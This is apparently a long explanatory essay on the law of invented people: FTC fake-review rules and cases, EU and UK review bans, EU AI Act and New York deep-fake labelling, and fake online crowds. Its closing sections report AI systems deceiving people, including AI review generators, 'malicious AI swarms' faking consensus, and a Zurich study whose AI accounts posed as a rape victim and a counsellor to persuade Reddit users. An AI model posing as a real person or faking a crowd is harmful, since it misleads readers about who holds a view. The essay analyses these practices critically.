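A lawyer would begin by classifying the text, because some parts of the rule cover only reviews and others only testimonials. A consumer review is an evaluation by a consumer, or a "purported consumer", on a website or section of a website dedicated to such evaluations. A star rating counts even without words. The reviewer doesn't have to have bought the product, because the FTC treats anyone who has used or otherwise experienced it as a consumer. A comment about kettles on Reddit is usually not a review, because Reddit is not dedicated to reviews, but it may be a testimonial if the seller paid for it.

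A consumer testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone who has used the product. The definition includes demonstrations and pictures of a person, so the silent sunscreen clip could qualify unless viewers could reasonably see it only as a scripted drama. A review also becomes a testimonial when the seller copies it into an advert.

The rule defines a reviewer as "the author or purported author" of a review. Maria Lopez is therefore legally the kettle's reviewer, even though a language model produced the text. A court can apply the rule to her without deciding whether an empty name refers to anything.

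### Three separate misrepresentations

Under section 465.2, a review or testimonial is unlawful if it materially misrepresents any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists;
- that the reviewer used or otherwise had experience of the product;
- what the reviewer's experience was.

The Maria Lopez review falsely represents that she exists. If the seller's real neighbour praises a kettle she has never touched, her review falsely implies that she has used it. If a customer whose kettle leaks writes that it "pours without dripping" in return for a refund, she has used the kettle but misreported what happened.

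Listing existence separately from use makes a difference when the person behind the invented names has used the product. A trade association asked the FTC to confirm that a business does not "create" a review that a real consumer writes. The FTC answered that the rule would apply if a business employed a real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. If she owns the product and likes it, all fifty reviews may describe it accurately, but she has still made up dozens of other customers.

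The FTC's draft would have banned any review by someone who does not exist, and two trade associations objected that this would cover satire. The FTC was unsure how much satire the draft would cover, but accepted that it might prohibit speech that deceives nobody, such as the use of virtual influencers, so it added the word "materially". Lil Miquela can therefore promote a kettle to an audience that understands she is computer-made. A seller who passed her off as a human customer would misrepresent that she exists, and this could be material, as the hidden prop was in the sandpaper case.

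Sellers may also use an actor to portray a real customer. An AI-generated woman could probably likewise speak a real customer's words, although the FTC discussed only actors. An honest review under an assumed name, like Jane's, should usually be safe too, because few shoppers would choose differently if they knew her real name.

### What the business must have known

The rule has no knowledge requirement for a business that writes, creates or sells a fake review itself. If the business instead buys a review or circulates a testimonial, the FTC must show that it knew or should have known about the misrepresentation. The same standard applies when a business gets reviews for other websites from its own staff or their close relatives. These provisions exempt businesses that merely host customers' reviews or send past buyers a general request for reviews.

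The FTC expects a business to look into warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product, but "should have known" does not require it to investigate every review it buys. In its explanation, the agency also mentions its allegations that Google gave radio presenters a script praising a phone and refused to supply the phone when they asked for it. Such a request is a warning sign because the presenter may well not have used the product.

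In the earlier example, an employee published AI-written filler quotes in good faith. The shop had still created the quotes and used them to sell kettles, so it probably broke the rule. It would be liable for any injury to consumers regardless of what it knew. To get civil penalties, the FTC would also have to prove "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the practice was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The shop might therefore avoid a penalty if it made an honest mistake, but that would be much harder for a seller who deliberately ordered five fake customers.

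### The current penalty

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The figure dates from January 2025 and would normally have risen with inflation in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed for the adjustment. The White House budget office therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

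Courts decide how many violations a seller has committed, and they can set a penalty well below the maximum. They must consider factors such as the seller's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. If a court counted each of five fake kettle reviews as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $265,440.

### A film critic and thousands of dates

Regulators and private plaintiffs brought cases over invented people before the rule existed. In 2000 and 2001, adverts for several Columbia Pictures films quoted David Manning, supposedly a critic at *The Ridgefield Press*, a real newspaper in Connecticut. A marketing employee at Sony, Columbia's owner, had invented him. Manning called Heath Ledger, the star of *A Knight's Tale*, "this year's hottest new star". *Newsweek* exposed the invention in June 2001.

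Sony paid Connecticut $326,000 in 2002 and agreed to stop using invented critics. Film-goers in California also sued. Sony argued that the adverts had the same constitutional free-speech protection as the films, but a state appeals court disagreed in *Rezec v. Sony Pictures Entertainment* (2004) and treated the adverts as commercial speech. Sony settled the following year for $1.5 million without admitting liability, and people who had seen the films could claim $5 a ticket. Today Manning's praise would probably count as a testimonial under Part 465, because the adverts presented it as the opinion of someone who had watched the films.

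The FTC's dating cases relied on the general ban on deception, since an ordinary dating profile does not evaluate a product. In 2014 the agency took action against JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating websites. According to the complaint, people who set up a free profile soon received messages that seemed to come from interested members nearby, but they had to pay to reply. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which the FTC thought users were unlikely to notice, let alone understand. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misrepresenting who was on its sites. The case also involved subscriptions that renewed without proper consent, so the payment was not for the fake profiles alone.

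Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, had 28,417 staff-run profiles in 2014, all but three of them female, according to the FTC. The FTC said employees built these "engager" profiles using photographs and details from members who had been inactive for a year or more. A man who received a message might have seen a real woman's face, but she had not written to him. In 2016 the operators settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia over the fake profiles and the weak security behind a 2015 data breach. The judgment was for $17.5 million, but they paid only about $1.6 million because they could not afford the rest.

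### The tool that wrote reviews

The FTC objected to a tool designed to generate consumer reviews, offered by Rytr, a seller of an AI writing assistant (DLA Piper, 2025). According to the agency's 2024 complaint, a user could type a few words and receive a detailed review containing specifics the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The final order that year banned Rytr from providing any AI service for generating reviews or testimonials (LexBlog).

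In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the order, a step DLA Piper calls "exceptionally rare". The agency had reviewed the case in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the complaint did not meet the FTC Act's legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, had dissented in 2024, arguing that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

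That point is fair for general writing tools, which also help real customers write honest reviews, but it is weaker for a tool that adds experiences its user never mentioned. The reversal makes the FTC less likely to pursue toolmakers, but it doesn't protect a shop that uses such a tool to invent customers. Part 465 still covers anyone who sells finished fake reviews.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

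The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025, one of its first major steps under the rule, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). The FTC's template *Warning Letter* (2025) gave recipients five business days to describe how they planned to comply. Its summary of section 465.2 covers reviewers who never used the product or who misreport their experience, but omits reviewers who do not exist. The omission has no legal effect because the full rule was attached, but a manager who read only the summary could miss the ban on invented reviewers.

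In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which claimed its supplements would make children taller. The agency alleged that TruHeight's website had carried several thousand five-star "customer" reviews written by employees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* mentions one testimonial that claimed a twelve-inch growth spurt in six months, and says the employees' reviews were not based on their own use of the product. TruHeight also allegedly used bots posing as real users to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

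The employees who posed as customers were real, but that would not help TruHeight if those customers were invented. The settlement bans misrepresenting whether a reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer experienced, and it lists these separately, as the rule does. It included a $4 million judgment, partly suspended because the company and its two owners could not pay it all. MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* reports that they must pay $750,000 under the final order.

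The government sued Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026, seeking civil penalties. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a supposed home repair business that allegedly employed no technicians and created listings for fake local companies. Its owner, staff and their relatives allegedly gave these companies five-star reviews. They also allegedly bought more fake reviews and used real people's pictures to make reviews look genuine.

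In October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, after the FTC accused it of false promises and "deceptive review practices", according to Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). On 22 October the FTC (2026) announced a lawsuit over a government impersonation scheme that also allegedly used fake reviews. Some cases about reviews don't involve invented people. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several allegations, and the one about reviews was that it had suppressed negative ones, Newsroom America reports.

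In most of these cases, the FTC also alleged that the product or service was bad, so they are little guide to how hard the agency would pursue a seller whose product is as good as its fake reviews claim. The Manning case is closer to that situation, because film-goers saw the films the adverts had promised and still had a legal claim over the invented critic.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

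The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances. Two entries on reviews have applied since May 2022. One bans traders from stating that reviews come from "consumers who have actually used or purchased the product" without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check. The other bans submitting false consumer reviews, commissioning someone else to submit them, or misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products.

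Neither entry mentions whether the reviewer exists. The checking duty concerns whether consumers used or bought the product, and the directive does not define a "false" review. A review by an invented customer still falls within the ban, because no consumer had the experience described. An older blacklist entry also prohibits a trader from "falsely representing oneself as a consumer", which fits a seller who writes as Maria.

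The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake consumer reviews since 6 April 2025. It defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Under this definition too, a review must be based on a real person's experience, but the named reviewer doesn't have to exist. The Maria Lopez review is therefore fake under the Act, while Jane's honest review under the same name is not.

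One real customer who writes fifty reviews under fifty names is a harder case under the British definition. She could argue that each review is based on a person's genuine experience, her own. The best answer is that the reviews purport to describe fifty people's experiences, and she has had only one of them. The case is easier under the American rule, which bans falsely representing that a reviewer exists.

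European and British law are stricter in other ways. Regulators do not have to show that a blacklisted practice was likely to change anyone's decision, whereas the American rule requires a material misrepresentation. The UK requires anyone who publishes consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out, while the FTC's rule exempts businesses that merely host them. British law also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, which could cover a tool marketed for that purpose.

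The possible fines are larger too. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. EU countries must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of a company's turnover in the countries concerned when their authorities act together against a widespread infringement.

### Forty reviews, ten real emails

Suppose a shop uses AI to write 40 five-star reviews of a kettle and posts them in the "customer reviews" section of its website under invented names. It makes up 30 of them entirely. The other 10 paraphrase emails from 10 customers who have used the kettle.

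The 30 invented reviews break the American rule. Each falsely represents that its reviewer exists and has used the kettle, and the shop presumably posted them expecting them to influence shoppers. Because the shop created the reviews itself, the FTC would need to prove knowledge only to obtain penalties, not to establish the violation. A shop that made up 30 names could hardly deny knowing the reviews were fake. At one violation per review, the maximum penalty would be 30 × $53,088, or $1,592,640. The reviews are also false under EU law and fake under UK law, even if everything they say about the kettle is true.

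The other 10 reviews are closer to Jane's because each is based on a real customer's experience. The changed name alone is probably not material, since shoppers mainly care whether a customer found the kettle good. The shop has a good defence if it paraphrased the emails accurately, though a strict reader of the American rule could still object that the "purported author" of each review does not exist.

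The five-star ratings weaken that defence. Emails don't normally include ratings, and the FTC counts even a rating without text as a review. If a customer wrote that the kettle was "fine, but a bit noisy", a five-star rating under an invented name misreports her experience. So would a review in which the AI left out her complaint about the noise or changed a month's use to a year's.

| Group | US rule | EU blacklist | UK Act |
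|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wholly invented reviews | Unlawful: no such reviewers or experiences | Unlawful: false reviews | Unlawful: no person's genuine experience |
| Up to 10 accurate paraphrases | Probably lawful if the changed name is not material | Risky: the shop may be misrepresenting consumer reviews | Probably not fake, but the presentation could mislead |
| Any paraphrase that improves on the email | Unlawful if the change is material | Probably unlawful: misrepresents the customer's view | Probably unlawful: the added praise is not genuine |

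The 10 accurate paraphrases are riskier in Europe because the customers wrote private emails and never submitted reviews. In the UK, the shop could also mislead people by choosing only the happiest customers who emailed and presenting them as ordinary reviewers. It should delete the 30 invented reviews and ask the 10 customers for permission to quote them. It could then move their comments out of the review section, remove the stars and label them "From customer emails, names changed". It should also keep the emails so that it can show a regulator that each quote came from a real customer.

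## Apply the labelling rules for synthetic performers and influencers

The kettle shop broke the rules on reviews by claiming customers it didn't have. Under the simpler labelling rules, a business has to tell viewers that the person on screen is synthetic, even if everything she says about the product is true. Lawmakers still have to decide which synthetic people need a label. The EU's definition seems at first to leave out people who never existed, while New York's covers only them.

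### "Existing persons" in the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose any deep fake they make with it. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be something that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful.

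The fake Mia Goth selfie easily fits the phrase "existing persons" because it looks like her, but the woman in the sunscreen advert looks like nobody in particular. If the phrase means actual individuals, a company could avoid the label by inventing a face instead of copying one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, close this gap. It is enough for the content to resemble someone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality", because the Commission considers that such content can be a major source of deception. An earlier draft, quoted in Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), already covered anything that "can exist or could have existed in reality", so the final version mainly added "plausibly".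 The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

### The four criteria

The Commission divides the definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them to be a deep fake:

- Resemblance: the content must be highly similar to its subject, though not identical.
- Existence: the subject must exist or be something that plausibly could. Dragons and elephants driving cars don't qualify.
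- Kind of subject: persons, objects, places, entities and events all count, and "persons" expressly includes realistic AI-generated personas.
- False appearance: the content must be capable of misleading someone about whether it is authentic or truthful.

Under the false-appearance criterion, authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, including whether real people took part, while truthfulness concerns the facts it conveys. The sunscreen advert can be truthful about the cream and still falsely appear authentic, because viewers think a real woman applied it.

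Whether content is a deep fake depends on how it would appear, given its message, its setting and what the audience expects. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Photorealism makes a deep fake more likely but isn't decisive. For example, special effects in a film probably need no label, because audiences don't expect them to be authentic, but a fully AI-generated actor in the same film probably does need one.

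The audience test is stricter than the FTC's, which considers consumers who act reasonably. The European Commission rejects an "average" viewer as the standard. An advert may need a label if it would mislead children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, and the company can foresee that they will see it. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' data, older people were much worse than young adults at spotting AI portraits, so a company that tested its sunscreen clip only on young adults could wrongly conclude that the clip needed no label. But the company doesn't have to consider people who see the clip only through a repost it couldn't foresee.

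The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or business that decides to use the AI system and how to use it. A brand that orders an advert from an agency, and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, is not a deployer, nor is a platform that only hosts the advert. Purely personal use is exempt, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an individual who regularly earns money from the activity counts as professional, which would include someone who runs a synthetic influencer for sponsors. A company outside the EU is also covered if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content.

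Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools or extra clicks by the time they first see the content, so a label only in an influencer's profile is unlikely to be enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes "AI-generated" icons that the Commission has proposed as visible labels. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German fair-competition body, concludes in *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* that AI models like Lil Miquela probably need labels, because they behave like human beings and even seem to have private lives. However, Article 50(4) applies only to content made with AI, so it would not cover a realistic virtual influencer made entirely with conventional computer graphics.

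A company that fails to label a deep fake risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small sunscreen company with a turnover of €2 million a fine of up to €60,000.

Maria Lopez's written review of how fast a kettle boils probably needs no label under these rules. AI-written text needs one only if someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest, and the guidelines exclude ordinary advertising text and product descriptions. EU consumer law still bans the review as false. A synthetic portrait beside Maria's name could need a label, but labelling it wouldn't make the review lawful, because the Commission treats labelling and consumer-law deception as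 separate questions.

### The synthetic influencer who tests a product

A company might call its sunscreen woman a fictional character. The Act has lighter rules for deep fakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Makers must still disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a notice at the start of a film.

The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is from its style, its setting and their own expectations. If they might be unsure, the lighter rules don't apply. When content is both informative and creative, the normal labelling rules apply. As in Searle's account of fiction, a maker can rely on make-believe only if the audience can recognise it.

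One of the Commission's examples closely matches the sunscreen advert. A realistic synthetic influencer tries out a sponsored real product in a video "focused solely on displaying the product functionalities". The Commission lists this among deep fakes that do not qualify for the lighter regime, so the video needs an ordinary label. The list also includes a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it.

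The word "solely" leaves some room for adverts to qualify. A comic short film in which a synthetic influencer flees from a giant tube of sunscreen might be evidently fictional even though a company paid for it. The law firm Reed Smith thinks advertising is unlikely ever to qualify. That is slightly stricter than the guidelines, which allow that some adverts might, but it is sensible advice for a company whose advert looks like a customer's own video.

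### Whether the Commission's reading fits the text

One argument against the Commission's reading is that, in ordinary English, a woman who could plausibly exist is not an existing woman. Another is that the reading makes "existing" nearly redundant. If the word only means "realistic", it excludes only content that nobody could mistake for reality, and that content already fails the false-appearance criterion.

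The resemblance criterion is also hard to apply to invented people. The Commission tells deployers to compare the content objectively with the subject it simulates and to look for distinctive features. This works for Goth, but an invented woman has no original. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used the guidelines to classify social media posts in *Drowning in AI Slop*, they similarly found it hard to assess resemblance to a specific real subject, so they judged whether each post looked like a genuine recording.

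Supporters of the broad reading rely mainly on the Act's purpose. Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, warns that a narrow reading could leave some synthetic media unlabelled, and argues for including deep fakes that show no identifiable person or thing. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, adds a textual argument that the definition's mention of "events" suggests it covers complete fabrications. This is a good point, because the most worrying fake event is usually one that never happened. If "existing events" meant only events that really happened, a fake video of an invented riot might not count as a deep fake of an event.

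Quine's distinction between two readings of "I want a sloop" suggests a better textual argument. "Resembles existing persons" could mean that the content resembles a particular person, or that it resembles existing people in general, as a lifelike mannequin does without looking like anyone in particular. On the second reading, the sunscreen woman meets the definition as written, and nobody has to ask who might plausibly exist. Wettbewerbszentrale takes a similar view of the German text, which refers to *wirkliche* ("real") persons. It thinks a picture can qualify by reproducing human physical features, even if it doesn't imitate a particular "Mehmet from Hesse", but notes that no court has decided the question.

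The Commission's conclusion is therefore defensible, although its phrase "can plausibly exist" stretches the text more than necessary. A court could still prefer the narrow reading, especially because companies can be fined under this definition and should be able to tell from the Act itself what it requires. But that reading would require a label for a real person's face but not for an equally convincing invented one. It would also do little to separate harmful content from harmless. In discussing where legitimate photo processing ends and deep fakes begin, Meding and Sorge (2024) mention software that makes everyone in a group photo smile with their eyes open. Those people all exist, but the picture may deceive viewers about much less than the sunscreen advert does.

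### New York's rule for unrecognisable performers

New York took almost the opposite approach. An amendment to section 396-b of its General Business Law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" synthetic performers. Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) explains that the duty applies only if the advert contains a digital asset, made with generative AI or a software algorithm, that the maker intends to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

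This law therefore does not cover depictions of recognisable real people. If viewers can recognise the woman in the sunscreen advert as a particular actress, she is not a synthetic performer, even if a computer generated every frame. This exclusion makes more sense given that other New York law lets a real person object to the commercial use of her likeness. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) notes that the state enacted this law on 11 December 2025 alongside a second AI law, which requires consent for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. Broadly, New York protects real people by requiring consent to use their likenesses, and requires disclosure to protect audiences when the performer is invented.

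Suppose an actress agrees to let a company generate a clip of her applying the cream in her bathroom. She has no complaint, but viewers may still believe she filmed herself. New York's law doesn't require a label if they can recognise her, whereas Article 50(4) probably does.

According to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, the duty applies to anyone in the business of dealing in property or services who creates or produces a commercial advert and has "actual knowledge" that it contains a synthetic performer. The duty may therefore not apply to a shop that accepts a finished clip from a supplier without knowing that it contains one. The definition of a synthetic performer also depends on the impression the maker intended to create. The EU test has neither condition, so New York's law gives advertisers more defences.

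The law has three main exceptions. A late amendment exempted audio-only adverts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025), so a synthetic customer on the radio needs no label. An advert that uses AI only to translate a human performer's words is also exempt. The last exception covers adverts for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, but the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp notes that the advert must use the synthetic performer in a way that is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". A trailer can show a game's synthetic hero without a label, but an advert in which a synthetic "player" praises the game in her living room would probably need one.

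The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If each unlabelled advert counts as one violation, ten would cost $46,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for a single fake review under the FTC's rule. McDermott adds that the law doesn't expressly let consumers sue, so the state attorney general or another state authority will probably enforce it.

Several questions remain open:

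- Is someone in the background a performer? The man reading a newspaper behind the kettle looks human, but he may not be giving a "performance". The law has no express exception for minor figures or for details that buyers don't care about.
- Does a still picture count? The definition includes a "visual performance", which could cover a model posing in a dress. A small portrait beside a review is more doubtful.
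- Who has to recognise the performer? A generated face might by chance match a dentist in Buffalo whom her patients would know at once. She is identifiable, but she is not obviously a "natural performer".
- What makes a disclosure conspicuous? The law doesn't prescribe any wording, size or position.

A cautious advertiser would label the man with the newspaper, because a short caption is easy to add. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* (2025) reports that the governor's office, in announcing the law, stressed that synthetic performers can undermine people's ability to "distill fact from fiction". A court that looked to that purpose might not require a label here, because a silent extra tells viewers very little that they would rely on.

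On the day New York enacted the law, the Trump administration announced an executive order aimed at overriding state AI rules. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but this one makes a federal challenge more likely.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) relies on its general rules against misleading adverts, and by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a general duty to label AI. Advertisers have to consider whether leaving out a disclosure would mislead people. A synthetic man in the background will rarely mislead anyone about something that matters, but a synthetic customer can. The advertising code also requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious, and to keep contact details for the person who gave it. The sunscreen company can't do this for a woman it invented,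 even if it adds a small "AI" tag.

Rijsbosch and colleagues list California and China among the places that now require AI content to carry a marking or disclosure. California's AI Transparency Act mainly regulates large providers of AI tools, which must build hidden markings into images, video and audio and offer users a visible label. These requirements apply whether or not the content shows a real person.

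The table compares these rules with those on reviews and identity. "Excluded" means the rule does not apply if viewers recognise the performer as a real one.

| Rule | Real referent | Does it cover the invented woman in the sunscreen advert? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), as the Commission reads it | Irrelevant | Yes, the advert needs a label |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on the narrow reading | Required | No |
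| New York section 396-b | Excluded | Yes, the advert needs a conspicuous disclosure |
| New York law on dead people's likenesses | Required | No |
| UK advertising code | Irrelevant | Yes, if the advert misleads viewers |
| California AI Transparency Act | Irrelevant | Yes, but the duty is mainly on the toolmaker |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | Irrelevant | Yes, if she appears to be a customer and this is material |
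| EU and UK bans on fake reviews | Irrelevant | Yes, if the company presents the clip as a customer's review |
| US aggravated identity theft | Required | No |

### Labels where nobody is misled

Retailers object that the EU rules demand labels on harmless adverts. In June 2026 EuroCommerce, a trade association whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, asked the Commission to exempt AI adverts that are not meant to mislead, according to The Standard's *AI generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules*. The Decoder's *The EU doesn't really know what a deepfake is* gives the association's example of a sofa in an AI-generated living room. EuroCommerce argued that requiring labels on such pictures would put them on a huge share of advertising and make them less useful to consumers. The fashion retailer Zalando says that AI generates 90% of the marketing content on its platform.

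The final guidelines largely resolved the sofa example. A real product shown against an AI-generated background is not a deep fake, as long as the advert is unlikely to mislead people about the product. The Commission was right not to exempt adverts merely because the advertiser meant no harm. The sunscreen company could say that it only wanted to sell sunscreen, and regulators would struggle to prove otherwise, but viewers would be just as mistaken whatever the company intended.

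The objection is stronger when people are mistaken about something that doesn't matter to them, such as whether a camera filmed the man with the newspaper. Neither Article 50(4) nor New York's law expressly requires the mistake to be material. Wettbewerbszentrale thinks courts might add such a threshold to the EU rule, so that a label is needed only where the content could significantly influence the audience's behaviour. That threshold would be reasonable for background extras. For a synthetic person who uses or recommends the product, a fixed duty to label is better. The company already knows she is synthetic, and a regulator would otherwise need evidence about viewers in every case.

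Research offers some support for the worry about too many labels. In the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, labels can help people recognise AI content, and users generally want all such content labelled. But labels can also make people doubt true claims and make unlabelled misleading content more believable. A shopper used to seeing labels may take a missing one as a sign that the woman on screen is real.

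Labels can also convey too little. Interface, a European think tank, objects that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deep fake. Viewers who see "AI-generated" learn that no camera filmed the sunscreen woman, but not whether any customer liked the cream. The label would be the same whether the company gave her a real customer's words or made them up. "AI-generated person, not a customer" would correct the belief that viewers are more likely to rely on, which is that she is a customer.

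So far, missing labels are a bigger problem than unnecessary ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts examined 500 of them. Only 33% of the deep fakes they identified in areas such as elections and public security had a label from the platform. The rate may differ for adverts. Platforms also have their own duties under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, which recommends such labels but does not strictly require them.

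The researchers also tested whether platforms label invented people. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street, and uploaded the results without labelling them. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 5 of 8 on YouTube, 10 of 17 on TikTok and 7 of 17 on X. Of the 17 original files, 15 carried detectable signs of their AI origin, so the platforms could have avoided most of the misses. The platforms also removed many of these signs, which makes the invented person harder to recognise as AI-generated when someone downloads the file and posts it on another platform.

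## Judge invented profiles that act as a crowd

The retired nurse in Ohio might post that her town should build a bypass. It would be hard to find anything false in that, because whether to build a road is a matter of opinion and plenty of real people may agree with her. But people who read the discussion to see how the town feels will count her as a supporter, even though she doesn't exist.

Faking a crowd is an old trick. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) cites an example from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. To convince Brutus that the public supports him, Cassius fakes letters "in several hands" that seem to come from several citizens. Brutus could agree with everything in the letters and still be wrong about how many Romans had written to him.

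### The false headcount

Suppose 100 real residents comment on the bypass and 30 of them favour it. An operator then adds 60 invented supporters, each with a different name, face and way of writing. Apparent support rises from 30% to 56% (90 of 160 commenters), though no resident has changed her mind. Each of the 60 comments may give a sensible reason for building the road, but together they create the false belief that 90 people in the discussion want it.

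If *n* real people comment and a share *s* of them favour the plan, the number of invented supporters needed to raise apparent support to *t* is:

k = n(t − s) ÷ (1 − t)

In the bypass example, 40 fake profiles produce a tie, 180 raise support to 75%, and 600 raise it to 90%. Larger discussions take more fakes to sway, so a small local consultation is much easier to distort than a national one. Among 10,000 real commenters, the same 60 fakes would raise support only from 30% to 30.4%.

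A headcount can be false even if a person writes every comment. If one resident who wants the bypass runs all 60 accounts by hand, each comment does come from a resident who wants the bypass, but a reader who thinks 60 different residents wrote them is mistaken. The FTC took a similar view of a customer who writes fifty reviews under fifty names.

Invented profiles can mislead even sensible readers, who know that people who comment online are a poor sample of a town. A reader who draws no conclusion about the town can still be wrong about the discussion, and the operator has skewed an already poor sample further in his favour. A councillor who considers only the reasons people give, and ignores how many gave them, loses little beyond the time spent reading 60 extra comments.

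### How common these crowds are and whether they work

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible use of AI, the "malicious AI swarm", in which software agents keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to replies and need little human oversight. Older bots tended to repeat one another, so detectors look for accounts whose activity is suspiciously similar. Agents with their own slang and posting hours are harder to catch that way.

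Schroeder and colleagues emphasise the danger of "synthetic consensus". Invented users in separate communities post the same view and like one another's posts, so that people who normally disagree seem to have reached that view independently. Like the five invented kettle reviews, 60 accounts run by one operator should count as one piece of evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and one of their own examples is a reason for caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation staffed by humans, ran fake accounts on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and they had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach or persuade more people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious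 AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, argues that effective campaigns still depend on networks of local people, so mixtures of humans and AI are more likely than fully automated crowds.

AI-run profiles are hard to count because the most successful ones have not been identified. A count of deleted accounts misses them, and a count based on detection software will include some real people, because software often misjudges single faces and reviews. Guesses vary widely. In the comments on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one reader called Reddit "basically 95% bots" and another had no doubt that the members of a video-game group there were human, but neither offered a count. This uncertainty can also hurt real users, since an opponent can dismiss a genuine critic as a bot.

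### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The article those readers were discussing was about r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich answered posts through AI-powered accounts without telling anyone. The forum's moderators made this public in April 2025.

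The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, the language models saw only the post. For "personalised" ones, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier activity. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, software wrote 16 candidates and picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

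Some of the accounts used invented personal histories. The moderators' announcement, which appears in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" how arguments about men and women hurt people there.

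The draft reports these results:

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

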